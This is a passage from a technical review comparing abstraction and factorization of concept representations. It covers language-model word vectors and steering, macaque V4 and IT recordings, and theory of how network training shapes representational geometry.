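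Park and colleagues acknowledge in the hierarchy paper that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions, and report several controls. They used 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. When they replaced a category's true parent with a random one, the cosine between the parent and the step from parent to child was far from zero. They take this as evidence that high dimensionality does not explain the orthogonality they found.

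This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a large negative cosine is expected whenever unrelated vectors are nearly orthogonal. If *x* and *y* are unrelated vectors of equal length, *x*·*y* is about zero, so the step *x* − *y* has a cosine of about −0.71 with *y*. The control does show that a child's vector contains its own parent's vector and not a random category's.

Their other control shuffles the word vectors, so a word's vector no longer has any link to its meaning. The orthogonality survives because every word in a subcategory also belongs to the parent category. To see this with plain averages, suppose the parent has *n* words whose vectors have length 1 and are mutually perpendicular. The parent's average has a squared length of 1/*n*, and its dot product with the average of any subset is also 1/*n*. The difference between the two averages is therefore exactly perpendicular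 to the parent's average, whatever the words mean.

To break this link, Park and colleagues separately sampled 70 percent of the words in each category. The real word vectors stayed nearly orthogonal, while the shuffled ones had cosines of around −0.2. The same calculation gives −0.24 for a child with half of its parent's words and −0.16 for one with a quarter. Their estimator is more complex than a plain average, but the agreement suggests that the shuffled cosines differ from zero because of this sampling.

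The reply therefore partly succeeds. Words in a real category share a component that reappears when it is estimated from a different sample of those words. Words left out of the estimate also had the component, but not after shuffling. This consistency across words resembles abstraction more than factorization. The controls don't show that the right angle reflects meaning, because two unrelated components would also be nearly perpendicular in 2,048 dimensions. They also concern categories and subcategories, not separable concepts such as language and gender.

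Another test of the causal inner product is whether it helps with a practical task. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, tried to carry concept directions from one language to another, which is a transfer test with language as the context. They compared alignment with and without whitening across 17 models and four language pairs. Whitening improved alignment in 50.3 percent of the comparisons. A control that applied the same amounts of stretching along random directions improved it in 51.0 percent. Neither version helped overall, so the real directions had no detectable value for this task.

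This result counts against one use of the inner product, but the test may not be fair, because Acharya and colleagues appear to apply to activations the transformation that Park and colleagues derive for word vectors. Activations need the inverse transformation. There is also some evidence for whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that features learned from a model's unwhitened word vectors had no coherent meaning, although this finding rests on inspecting examples.

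### A threshold that stops working

The harm from a slanted code is easiest to see when a decoder trained in one context keeps its threshold in another. In this example, the code is the 60-degree parallelogram with |*a*| = |*b*| = 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction. A decoder trained to read shape from red pictures has weights along *a*. Measured from the overall mean, its reading is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 for the red square and −1 + 0.5 = −0.5 for the red circle, so its threshold is halfway between them, at 0.5.

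Changing the colour from red to blue subtracts 2*b* from the response, which lowers the reading by 2*a*·*b* = 1. The blue square's reading is now 0.5, at the threshold, so the decoder misclassifies it half the time. The blue circle's reading is −1.5, four standard deviations below the threshold, so the decoder almost never misclassifies it. The average error on blue pictures is 25 percent, although α is 1. Moving the threshold to −0.5, the midpoint for blue, reduces this error to 2.3 percent, as the re-centred transfer formula predicts.

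| Angle between *a* and *b* | Factorization score | Error with the red threshold | Error after re-centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 80° | 0.97 | 5.0% | 2.3% |
| 70° | 0.88 | 13% | 2.3% |
| 60° | 0.75 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 45° | 0.5 | 40% | 2.3% |

At 80 degrees, the factorization score is 0.97 and the error is 5 percent, twice the error at a right angle. The shift in the reading is also proportional to the length of *b*, which the score ignores. If the effect of colour doubles, the error at 80 degrees rises to 14 percent, but the score stays at 0.97. A high factorization score is therefore less reassuring when the concept being read is weak and the other is strong.

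With an interaction, the red shape vector is 2(*a* + *k*), and the midpoint between square and circle still moves by 2*b* when the colour changes. The shift along the decoder's weights is

$$\frac{2\,b\cdot(a+k)}{|a+k|}$$

For a decoder trained on blue, *a* − *k* replaces *a* + *k*. Both shifts are zero exactly when *b* is orthogonal to *a* and *k*, which is also when the averaged factorization score for shape is 1. So although the averaged score fails as a test of abstraction, it correctly tests whether a threshold carries over, while α measures whether the direction does. If the noise is equal in all directions and the decoder's weights follow the shape vector, ordinary cross-condition generalization needs both the direction and the threshold to carry over.

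Another remedy, besides re-centring, is to train the decoder on both colours. It can then use just the part of *a* that is perpendicular to *b*. In the 60-degree parallelogram this part has length 0.87, and the decoder makes 4.2 percent errors in either colour with a single threshold. Most of the 25 percent error therefore comes from training only on red pictures. The remaining gap, between 4.2 and 2.3 percent, comes from discarding the part of the shape signal that overlaps with colour.

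### Interference between concept vectors

The same overlap affects edits that add a concept vector to a representation. In the parallelogram, adding 2*a* to the mean response for the blue circle gives exactly the mean response for the blue square. But it also changes the reading of a colour probe with weights along *b* from −1.5 to −0.5. That change is half the distance between the red and blue readings for the same shape, and it brings the reading to the threshold of a probe trained on circles. If *a* and *b* were orthogonal, the reading would not change.

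The edit was correct here, because the result is still the response to a blue picture. The error comes from the probe, whose weights overlap with the shape vector. A colour probe that used only the part of *b* perpendicular to *a* would give the same reading before and after the edit.

Park and colleagues prove the equivalent condition for a language model's output. If adding a vector changes one concept and leaves a separable one unchanged, the vector is orthogonal to the second concept's readout direction, which is a difference between word vectors such as "roi" minus "king". The theorem doesn't constrain the ordinary angle between the vectors added to change each concept. These vectors can overlap without interfering if the model reads each concept along a direction orthogonal to the other concept's vector.

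An average can hide interference in individual cases. Park and colleagues calculated that adding a plant-to-animal vector in Gemma-2B raised the log-odds of an animal word over a plant word by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of a reptile word over a mammal word should not have changed, and the average change was only −0.06, but the standard deviation across word pairs was 1.2. A change of 1.2 in log-odds multiplies the odds by more than three, so the vector altered the odds within many pairs.

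Adding a probe's weights instead of a difference between means causes a different error. In the 60-degree parallelogram, a shape probe with weights perpendicular to *b* is unaffected by colour, and a colour probe with weights perpendicular to *a* is unaffected by shape, but the two weight vectors meet at 120 degrees. Moving a red circle's response along the shape weights until its shape reading matches a square's therefore also moves its colour reading halfway from red to blue. In a rectangle, the weights and the difference vectors point in the same directions, so adding either gives the same edit.

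Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, treat this as a general problem with adding probe weights to representations. They argue that no flat geometry can capture how a model's representations determine its outputs, including any geometry with one fixed inner product, such as the causal inner product after whitening. Their alternative, dual steering, takes the average of the word vectors, weighted by the model's output probabilities, adds the probe weights to it, and then finds a representation that produces the new average. Among all representations with the same probe reading, this one changes the output probabilities least, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution.

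The further guarantee that dual steering disturbs other concepts as little as possible requires an assumption about the output probabilities. For pairs of words that differ in the target concept, such as "father" and "mother", each word's probability must equal the probability of the concept's value times the probability of everything else about the word. The logarithm of this product is a sum with no interaction term, so the guarantee relies on the log-probabilities being additive.

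## Both measures applied to the primate visual system

Lindsey and Issa found that factorization increases from V4 to IT, two late stages of the macaque ventral stream, and Yang and colleagues found that abstraction does too. Both teams used neural recordings that Majaj, Hong and colleagues published in 2015, so the two results are not independent. They also don't test whether one property implies the other, because the teams studied different concepts.

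### Earlier work on what IT keeps

*Untangling invariant object recognition* (DiCarlo and Cox, 2007) introduced the untangling hypothesis, which holds that the ventral stream untangles object manifolds. An object manifold is the surface formed by the responses to one object across all its positions, poses and backgrounds.

The hypothesis leaves open what happens to position and pose. Hong, Yamins and colleagues (2016) addressed this in a paper whose title states the finding, *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream*. Category-orthogonal properties can change while the object's category stays the same. The finding means that a simple readout can recover pose and position more easily at later stages of the stream. It doesn't establish that directions of neural activity are at right angles, because "orthogonal" describes the properties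 rather than those directions.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) compared single neurons in the face patches of IT with single units in models designed to infer the separate factors behind visual data. They found model units that responded like individual neurons. This result is relevant to the strictest sense of disentanglement, in which each unit represents one concept.

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) found that the orthogonality of class and non-class information is one of several factors that determine how well a classifier learns from a few examples.

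### Factorization and invariance in V4 and IT

The images in the 2015 recordings show 64 objects, with identity varied independently of pose and background. Lindsey and Issa analysed 128 multi-unit sites in each area. A multi-unit site records the combined spikes of neurons near one electrode. Using equal numbers of sites matters because factorization scores tend to rise with the number of dimensions.

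The averaged factorization score rose from V4 to IT for both identity and position. Invariance also rose, which agrees with Rust and DiCarlo's (2010) finding that selectivity and tolerance both increase from V4 to IT. IT therefore discards some of the variation in pose and background, and a larger share of the remaining variation lies outside the directions that carry identity than in V4.

The two changes have a cumulative effect on an identity readout. Lindsey and Issa also computed invariance within the identity subspace, the leading components that account for 90 percent of the variance due to identity. Invariance was higher there than in the full space because factorization places much of the variance from other sources outside this subspace.

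### A rotation that lowers factorization alone

To test whether the angle matters for decoding, Lindsey and Issa changed it in the recorded data. They computed the mean response to each object and ran one PCA on these means and another on the deviations from them, which come from changes in pose and background. Then they rotated the set of means so that its first component lay along the first component of the deviations, its second along the second, and so on, leaving the deviations unchanged.

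Suppose two objects have mean responses at +1 and −1 on one axis, and the responses to each object have a standard deviation of 0.5 along that axis and 2 along a perpendicular axis. The perpendicular axis holds 94 percent of the variance within objects, so with a 90 percent cut-off it alone forms the other-parameter subspace, and identity has a factorization score of 1. A linear decoder makes 2.3 percent errors. Rotating the means by 90 degrees puts them on the axis with the large spread. The score then falls to 0 and the error rises to 31 percent, although the variance between objects and the variance within them stay the same.

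In the recordings, the rotation left invariance unchanged, lowered factorization and strongly reduced object decoding accuracy in both areas. How well a linear decoder can identify objects from these neurons therefore depends on the direction of the variation due to pose and background as well as its amount.

How much it matters is harder to judge, because the rotation is an extreme one. Matching the components in order gives the smallest average separation between objects, relative to the spread within them, of any rotation. In the example, rotating the means by 45 degrees produces 7 percent errors, compared with 2.3 percent originally and 31 percent at 90 degrees. The experiment shows that the actual arrangement is far better than the worst one. Random rotations of the means would show how much better it is than an arrangement with no organisation.

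The rotation also changes the covariance of all the responses taken together, although Lindsey and Issa describe it as leaving "all other activity statistics completely intact", including the covariance structure. It does preserve the covariance within objects and the amount of variance between them. In the example, the variances along the two axes go from 4 and 1.25 to 5 and 0.25. The participation ratio, a measure of dimensionality equal to the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances of the components, drops from 1.57 to 1.10. In this manipulation, dimensionality therefore falls along with factorization.

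Abstraction probably doesn't explain the drop in decoding. In the two-by-two notation, with object identity in place of shape, the rotation changes the direction of *a* but not its length, and leaves *b* and *k* unchanged. If *a* and *k* started out orthogonal, the rotation could therefore only move α for identity further from zero.

### Scene parameters in a library of networks

The recordings did not vary background, lighting, pose and viewpoint one at a time, so Lindsey and Issa used artificial networks as indirect evidence. They scored a library of networks on all four parameters, measured how well each network matched brains and behaviour, and tested whether networks with higher scores matched better. They reasoned that if so, the brain probably has the property being scored.

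Most of the networks used the ResNet-50 architecture but differed in training. Some learned to classify objects. Others learned without labels, either by contrasting pairs of images, as in SimCLR and MoCo, or through auxiliary tasks such as restoring colour.

The neural match was an encoding fit, in which ridge regression predicted the response of each neuron or voxel (a small volume of tissue measured by functional MRI) from the leading 300 principal components of a network layer. For behaviour, a classifier trained on the layer identified objects in the images that humans and monkeys had classified. One comparison used the difficulty of each image, and the other used how often the object in each image was mistaken for each alternative.

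Lindsey and Issa count 12 datasets. Six are from macaques, two each for V4, IT and behaviour, and six are from humans, two each for V4, higher visual cortex (HVC) and behaviour. The 12 datasets come from only five studies, and all four behavioural datasets come from one study that tested both species, so agreement across the 12 is weaker evidence than agreement across 12 separate experiments would be.

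Trained networks had higher factorization scores than an untrained ResNet-50 for all four parameters. Across the library, higher factorization of each parameter went with a better match to the brain and behavioural data. Invariance gave a mixed picture:

| Parameter | Higher factorization and brain match | Higher invariance and brain match | Typical effect of training on invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
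| Background | better match | better match | rises |
| Lighting | better match | better match | rises |
| Object pose | better match | no relation or worse match | falls |
| Camera viewpoint | better match | no relation or worse match | falls |

A network that resembles visual cortex thus tends to discard some information about background and lighting but keep information about where things are and how they are oriented. This fits the earlier finding about category-orthogonal properties in IT. One reviewer found the comparison uninformative, since an invariant network loses information and researchers already knew that the ventral stream isn't invariant to these parameters. Lindsey and Issa replied that the contrast between parameters was not obvious in advance. Their reply seems right, because a general loss of information would not explain why invariance to background and lighting helps.

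The pattern held when Lindsey and Issa used only ResNet-50 networks, and when they used the covariance-based score. For pose and viewpoint, they also recomputed the scores from natural films, and factorization again predicted a better match while invariance did not.

Some of the correlation may reflect differences in how the models were trained. A reviewer asked for separate correlations within each type of model, but Lindsey and Issa reasonably declined because there were relatively few models and the differences between types were an important source of variance. The check with ResNet-50 networks holds the architecture constant but varies the training method.

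### Classification and dimensionality as rival explanations

Networks that classify objects better also tend to predict activity in visual cortex better, until further gains in classification stop improving prediction. Factorization could be a by-product of good classification, in which case it would not improve prediction on its own.

Lindsey and Issa tested this with linear regressions that predict a network's match to the brain from its classification accuracy, with or without a factorization score. They describe fitting each regression on 80 percent of the networks, testing it on the other 20 percent, and averaging over 100 random splits. Factorization significantly improved the predictions. Their plots for IT and HVC, which use the factorization of object pose, give these correlations between predicted and actual match:

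| Dataset and type of match | Classification alone | With pose factorization, PCA-based | With pose factorization, covariance-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque IT multi-units, encoding fit | −0.10 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Macaque IT single units, encoding fit | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Human HVC, first dataset, encoding fit | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Human HVC, second dataset, encoding fit | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
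| Macaque IT multi-units, similarity matrix | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Macaque IT single units, similarity matrix | 0.18 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Human HVC, first dataset, similarity matrix | 0.23 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Human HVC, second dataset, similarity matrix | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The improvement is large in every row, but the correlations reflect how the networks rank, not how well any of them predicts the brain. In the first human dataset, the encoding fits range only from about 0.03 to 0.06. Lindsey and Issa did not correct these fits for measurement noise, but doing so would rescale every network's fit equally and would not change the ranking.

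Dimensionality is a more serious alternative explanation, because it raises factorization scores by chance and other researchers have linked it to better prediction of visual cortex. Lindsey and Issa measured each network's participation ratio on natural images and combined it with classification in place of factorization. For both V4 and IT/HVC, predictions were only slightly better than with classification alone, and significantly worse than with classification and factorization. They concede that some of factorization's predictive power may still come from its correlation with dimensionality.

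This control makes it unlikely that dimensionality explains the whole effect. However, it compares two regressions with two predictors each, and a single regression with all three predictors would show more directly what factorization adds. The claim about dimensionality also covers only the neural and fMRI data, not behaviour.

### From matching networks to the brain's own code

The similarity matrices in the table address an objection to the indirect argument. A reviewer pointed out that encoding fits allow an arbitrary linear mapping from network to brain. Such a mapping can turn slanted axes into perpendicular ones, as in the parallelogram examples. A good encoding fit is therefore only weak evidence about angles in the brain, because a factorized network and a slanted version of it could predict the same neurons about equally well, apart from the effects of the regression penalty and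 the limit of 300 components.

Lindsey and Issa agreed and extended their second comparison, which does depend on angles. It takes the dot product between the responses to every pair of images, once in the network and once in the brain, and correlates the two sets of values. The reviewer thought that factorization predicted this match poorly in the first version of the paper. While revising, Lindsey and Issa found a coding error that affected a few datasets. In the corrected results, factorization predicted the match at least as well as classification did in all V4 and IT or HVC datasets.

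This is the better evidence for their conclusion, but it is still indirect. Two similarity matrices can agree because of object categories or image brightness, and a third property that tends to accompany factorization in these networks could explain their resemblance to the brain. Lindsey and Issa call the analysis "primarily correlative" and their choice of scene parameters somewhat arbitrary. They propose training networks to increase factorization directly, to see whether the match to the brain improves, but they did not run that experiment.

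The journal assessed the paper more favourably after it was revised. At first it rated the evidence for the correlation as solid and asked for more evidence that neural responses are factorized. Its final assessment calls the evidence for the correlation convincing and doesn't mention the neural responses. The reviewer who had found the claim about the brain's strategy "not well-supported" did not raise that objection to the revised version. The direct evidence from neurons still comes from one set of recordings and concerns identity and position, while the results for background, lighting and viewpoint come from networks.

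A high score also doesn't show how the neurons are arranged. Lindsey and Issa list three arrangements that could produce similar scores, each with some support in visual cortex: each neuron could encode one variable, separate subregions could encode different variables with distributed codes, or each neuron could respond to a mixture of variables that are separated only in the population as a whole. Only the first would match what Higgins and colleagues were looking for.

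### Abstraction of limbs and naturalness

Yang and colleagues turned to the same recordings to test a prediction of their training theory, that abstraction is greater in later areas. They chose four of the object categories, which form a two-by-two grid:

| | No limbs | Limbs |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial | boats | tables |
| Natural | fruits | animals |

A table's legs count as limbs, so the two concept vectors for limbs are tables minus boats and animals minus fruits. The two for naturalness are fruits minus boats and animals minus tables.

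They averaged repeated presentations of each image and z-scored each site over all 3,200 images in the public release of the data. They weighted a category's eight objects equally in its mean response, so that objects with more images did not count more. The release has 88 sites in V4 and 168 in IT. In each of 500 bootstrap resamples, they redrew the objects and images, kept all 88 V4 sites and drew 88 of the IT sites at random.

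Both concepts were more abstract in IT:

| Concept | α in IT minus α in V4 | Transfer accuracy in IT | Transfer accuracy in V4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limbs | 0.676 | 59.9% | 37.1% |
| Naturalness | 0.682 | 65.5% | 38.9% |

The 95 percent bootstrap intervals for both differences in α exclude zero. For example, Yang and colleagues measured transfer accuracy by training a probe to tell boats from tables and testing it on fruits and animals. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

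One monkey supplied 70 of the 88 V4 sites but only 58 of the 168 IT sites, so a difference between the two animals could look like a difference between areas in the pooled analysis. In that monkey's data alone, however, the difference between areas was even larger. The other monkey's data showed a difference in the same direction but were noisier, because it had only 18 V4 sites.

The small number of categories is a more serious limit. The bootstrap resamples objects only within the four categories, so its intervals don't include uncertainty from the choice of categories. The 64 objects form eight categories of eight, which allow 70 different sets of four. Many of these sets would not form a sensible grid, but testing a few that do would show whether the increase is general. The concepts are also broad. Animals differ from tables in texture, outline and many other ways besides naturalness,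 so a shared direction could reflect any feature that fruits and animals have in common.

A permutation control helps little with this. Yang and colleagues shuffled the category labels and found α near zero on average in both areas. If the shuffle moves whole categories, it only exchanges the roles of *a*, *b* and *k*, so the null distribution has at most six different values. Exchanging *a* and *k* reverses the sign of α, so the average is zero regardless of the data. If the shuffle moves individual images between categories, it tests whether the categories differ at all, which isn't in doubt.

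### Why V4 transfer is below chance

The V4 probes did worse than guessing, with accuracies of 37 and 39 percent. This suggests that the concept vectors in the two contexts point in partly opposite directions, so that α is negative. If the probe's direction were unrelated to the concept in the new context, accuracy would be about 50 percent. A badly placed threshold alone wouldn't explain the result either, because when the direction is right and the noise is similar for both categories, a wrong threshold lowers the average accuracy but keeps it above 50 percent.

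If α is negative for both concepts, the interaction *k* is longer than either concept's own component. In this grid, *k* separates boats and animals from tables and fruits, a split that matches neither concept. V4 seems to group these categories mainly this way, perhaps because of some similarity in outline or texture, but the analysis does not identify the feature.

Noise could not produce this pattern on average, because it pulls α towards zero and transfer accuracy towards 50 percent. But the published summary gives no confidence intervals for the V4 accuracies themselves, so the evidence that V4 accuracy is below chance is weaker than the evidence that it is below IT accuracy.

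If the transfer results give the right signs, α is positive in IT and negative in V4. The two values differ by about 0.68, so α is between 0 and 0.68 in IT and between −0.68 and 0 in V4. IT is therefore at most moderately abstract on these concepts, and the increase from V4 to IT comes partly from reversed vectors becoming aligned rather than from weak alignment becoming strong.

α also limits *F*, the score that uses the other concept's full subspace, because α ≥ 2*F* − 1. In V4, α is negative, so *F* is below 0.5 for both concepts. In IT, α is below 0.68, so *F* is below about 0.84. Neither area therefore factorizes limbs and naturalness in every context, but the two concepts' averaged factorization scores could still be anywhere from 0 to 1.

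### Two results from one set of recordings

Yang and colleagues describe their result as consistent with the greater factorization that Lindsey and Issa found in IT. The results do agree, but this adds little support to either, because any peculiarity of these monkeys, electrodes or images would affect both analyses. This holds even though the teams did not use exactly the same sites (Lindsey and Issa had 128 in V4, and the public release has 88).

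The analyses also use different parts of the activity. Lindsey and Issa compared the directions that carry object identity with those that carry everything else. Limbs and naturalness are both part of object identity. Yang and colleagues averaged over pose and background before comparing vectors, which removes most of the variation that Lindsey and Issa were trying to separate from identity. An area could therefore improve on one measure but not the other.

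Existing recordings are enough for a joint test. The four category means determine *a*, *b* and *k* for limbs and naturalness, and hence α, *F* and the averaged factorization score for both concepts in both areas. For identity and viewing conditions, the public release labels images by two levels of variation, low and high. One could subtract the mean responses to two objects at each level and compute the cosine between the two differences. Comparing this cosine in V4 and IT would test whether the code for identity becomes more abstract between the two areas, as Lindsey and Issa found that it becomes more factorized.

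## How training produces abstraction, factorization or both

Recordings from V4 and IT can't show why IT is more abstract. Artificial networks are better for studying this because researchers can choose the inputs, labels and starting weights. A network that learns a separate label for each concept tends to develop abstract representations. Whether the directions that encode the concepts are also at right angles depends on how the labels are related.

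### Many tasks on the same variables

*Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) showed that ordinary classification training can produce abstraction. The inputs were generated from five latent variables, underlying properties that vary between inputs. A first network scrambled these variables into a sparse code with close to 200 dimensions, which was far from abstract. A second network was then trained on several yes-or-no classifications of each input. Each classification split the space of latent variables with a random flat boundary, so the correct answer usually depended on all five variables.

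They scored the last hidden layer in two ways, each using a linear decoder trained on one half of the latent space and tested on the other. The classifier score is the decoder's accuracy on a new yes-or-no question, which is nearly the same as CCGP. The regression score, *r*², measures how well a decoder predicts the values of the variables. It is stricter because even slight curvature in the code lowers it.

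A network with one task kept little more than the answer, so its responses fell along a line. Both scores then rose with the number of tasks and levelled off once the tasks outnumbered the latent variables. Harder versions of the training needed more tasks:

| Training | Tasks for a classifier score above 90% | Tasks for a regression score above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8 | 9 |
| Unequal numbers of yes and no answers | 9 | 9 |
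| Each task has labels in only half of the latent space | 14 | 14 |
| Each example has a label for only one task | 11 | 14 |

The tasks have to depend on the latent variables in a simple way. When Johnston and Fusi divided the latent space into a grid and randomly labeled each cell "yes" or "no", training did not recover the variables. But a network that learned 15 ordinary tasks stayed strongly abstract even when it also had to learn 45 grid tasks. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the ordinary tasks can share one low-dimensional structure, while each grid task adds its own small distortion.

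The result was similar for images. A network trained to recognize objects did not represent a chair's position or rotation abstractly. A few extra layers trained on tasks about those variables did, although their regression scores were only moderately high. Good object classification therefore does not by itself make the representation of an object's other properties abstract.

The paper's explanation is that training pushes the last hidden layer towards a linear transform of the answers. With *P* tasks and *D* latent variables, the answers vary in about min(*P*, *D*) main directions and are roughly linear in the variables. Once *P* reaches *D*, a layer close to a linear transform of the answers has to represent every variable roughly linearly.

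This argument does not determine the angles between the variables' directions. In the linear approximation, each latent variable moves the vector of answers along a random direction in *P* dimensions. With 10 tasks, two of these directions have an average factorization score of 1 − 1/10 = 0.9, while one variable scored against the other four together averages 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. With 100 tasks, the same two scores are 0.99 and 0.96. The angles in the hidden layer can differ from those in the answers. Neither of the paper's scores would detect directions that aren't perpendicular, because all five variables vary in the half of the space used to train the decoder.

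Johnston and Fusi compared their networks with the beta-VAE, a method designed for disentanglement. It learns without labels by compressing an input into a few units and reconstructing the input from them. A penalty with weight β pushes the units' activity towards independent standard normal distributions, in the hope that each unit will represent one latent variable. They gave the beta-VAE the same layer widths as their networks and varied β instead of the number of tasks. Many other beta-VAE architectures gave no better results.

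The comparison was uneven, because training on tasks gives a network information about which variables matter, and the beta-VAE gets no such information. Its penalty can't supply it either. Rotating each point about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre leaves a standard normal distribution unchanged, so the penalty stays the same, but the rotation turns straight lines into spirals and destroys abstraction. If the concepts are known in advance and labels are available, training on the labels is the more direct method.

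### Tanh against ReLU

The choice of activation function, the function that turns a neuron's summed input into its output, also matters. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared tanh, which is S-shaped and levels off at both ends, with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged.

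Their simplest task had four random clusters of inputs, two per class. Random clusters are nearly equidistant, so these inputs resemble the code with one neuron per picture, which has an α of 0. In networks with one hidden layer, tanh produced a high parallelism score and high CCGP for the trained label, while ReLU kept more of the inputs' arrangement. For groupings the networks had not learned, decoders became better at reading them from the ReLU networks and worse at reading them from the tanh networks.

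Alleman and colleagues traced the difference to the slope of the activation function. A ReLU neuron learns only from inputs that activate it, so training strengthens its initial preferences, even for one cluster over another in the same class. A tanh neuron learns least from inputs that drive it strongly in either direction, which evens out its responses within a class. When the researchers made ReLU level off at 1, it behaved almost identically to tanh. Shifting ReLU to be linear around zero had only a modest effect.

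The same difference appeared in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, although its size varied. Tanh favours abstraction but does not guarantee it. As the noise in the training inputs grew, the tanh networks switched abruptly from an abstract code to one that preserved the input geometry.

### The geometry of the best solution

Neither of these papers proves where training must end. Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove that α is exactly 1 for every concept at every global minimum of the training loss, under these assumptions:

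- The network has one hidden layer and minimizes squared error plus a small penalty on squared weights in both layers.
- The labels are the concepts themselves, each coded as +1 or −1.
- Every combination of labels has the same number of examples.
- Inputs from different classes are orthogonal, or vary with the labels at least as strongly as with anything else.
- A ReLU layer has at least two neurons per label. For the other activation functions in the proof, including tanh, the result holds as the layer becomes infinitely wide.

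The loss is hard to analyze as a function of the weights because it has many minima. Wang and colleagues rewrite it as a function of how the hidden neurons' response patterns are distributed. This makes the problem convex, so any solution that satisfies the conditions for a minimum is a global minimum. They solve these conditions exactly and find that, at the optimum, the dot products between hidden responses match those between the label vectors, up to an overall scale and an added constant. Neither affects the angles between concept vectors.

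The hidden layer therefore has the same geometry as the labels. Two labels, each +1 or −1, give the corners of a square, three give the corners of a cube, and so on. The optimum is factorized in every context as well as abstract. Making one label larger than the other stretches the square into a rectangle but keeps both properties.

The activation function still determines how single neurons respond. In the optimal ReLU network, each active neuron responds to one value of one label, such as "square", so the code also meets the strictest definition of disentanglement, whereas neurons in a tanh network can mix the labels freely. This is a reason to prefer ReLU when the goal is one concept per unit, even though tanh did better on abstraction in the earlier experiments.

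The result is weaker for deeper networks. Wang and colleagues find a solution that is abstract in every layer and prove that it is a strict local minimum, but lower minima may exist.

### When one label predicts the other

The requirement of equal numbers makes the labels uncorrelated, so the proof doesn't cover data in which most squares are red. A linear network, which has no activation function, shows what can happen. Suppose all the inputs are orthogonal to each other and the weight penalty is very weak. The penalty is smallest when the two layers share the work equally, and the hidden response to a label vector *y* is then, up to rotation and scale,

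$$h = C^{-1/4}\,y$$

where *C* is the correlation matrix of the labels. If the labels are uncorrelated, *C* is the identity matrix and the hidden layer is a square. Otherwise, the hidden layer pushes the rare combinations further from the centre than the common ones, which turns the square into a rhombus:

| Share of pictures that are red squares or blue circles | Correlation of shape and colour | α for both concepts | Angle between the concept axes | Factorization score |
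|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 90° | 1 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 1 | 74° | 0.93 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 1 | 60° | 0.75 |
| 97.5% | 0.95 | 1 | 44° | 0.48 |

Correlated labels thus leave the code perfectly abstract but slanted, so a probe's threshold can fail to transfer. The slant also depends on the inputs. If every picture in a class were identical and the four classes were orthogonal, the network could fit all four exactly, and just as easily however often each appeared, so the code would remain a square. Real data lie somewhere between these cases. The calculation doesn't apply to ReLU networks, where the effect of correlated labels is still an open question.

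Targets can also overlap when the four combinations are equally common. If the target vectors for shape and colour meet at 60 degrees, the hidden axes of the same linear network meet at about 74 degrees, slightly less than halfway from 60 degrees to a right angle. For factorization, the safest design has one output per concept, equal numbers of each combination and a weight penalty. Without the penalty, the output layer could compensate for any slant in the hidden axes without increasing the error, so training would not favour a right angle.

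### What sets the final alpha

A global minimum is an ideal end point of training. Real networks often finish with a much lower α, and α can rise and fall during training. For example, Yang and colleagues trained a deep convolutional network whose α peaked and then settled well below 1. Their theory is meant to explain the whole course of training.

They solve a linear network with one hidden layer, two concepts and the symmetry that keeps *a*, *b* and *k* orthogonal. At every moment the output weights take their best values, so only the learning of the first layer takes time. Let λ be the strength (the variance, up to scale) of one component of the hidden code, such as shape or the interaction. It grows at the rate

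$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda_x\lambda_y}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2}$$

where λ<sub>x</sub> and λ<sub>y</sub> are the strengths of the same component in the inputs and the targets, and γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is weaker.

Late in training γλ is large, and the rate is close to 2λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>y</sub>/(γλ). A quantity whose growth slows in this way increases as the square root of time, with a size proportional to the square root of λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>y</sub>. The ratio of the interaction to shape therefore settles at

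$$q = \sqrt{v_x v_y}, \qquad \alpha_{\text{final}} = \frac{1-q}{1+q}$$

where *v*<sub>x</sub> and *v*<sub>y</sub> are the ratios of interaction variance to shape variance in the inputs and the targets. With ratios of 0.7 and 0.1, *q* is 0.26 and the final α is 0.58. The inputs alone have an α of 0.18 and the targets 0.82, so the hidden layer ends up between them.

If either ratio is zero, the final α is 1. Targets with one label for shape and another for colour meet this condition because they contain no interaction. A four-way classifier has a separate output for each combination, such as "red square" or "blue square", so its targets form the code with one neuron per picture, which has a ratio of 1. With the same inputs, its final α would be only 0.09. Both sets of labels identify all four classes, but only the separate shape and colour labels indicate which classes have a shape or colour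 in common.

### Small initial weights and extra layers

Early in training γλ is small, and each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>y</sub>. In the example with ratios of 0.7 and 0.1, that product is 0.07 times as large for the interaction as for shape, so if both start equally weak, the interaction takes about 14 times as long to reach a given strength. Until then the hidden layer contains shape but almost no interaction, so α rises above its final value.

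The size of this overshoot depends on the initial weights. These values come from solving the equation for the same example, starting from an α of 0:

| Initial strength γλ of shape and interaction | Highest α during training | Final α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.58 |

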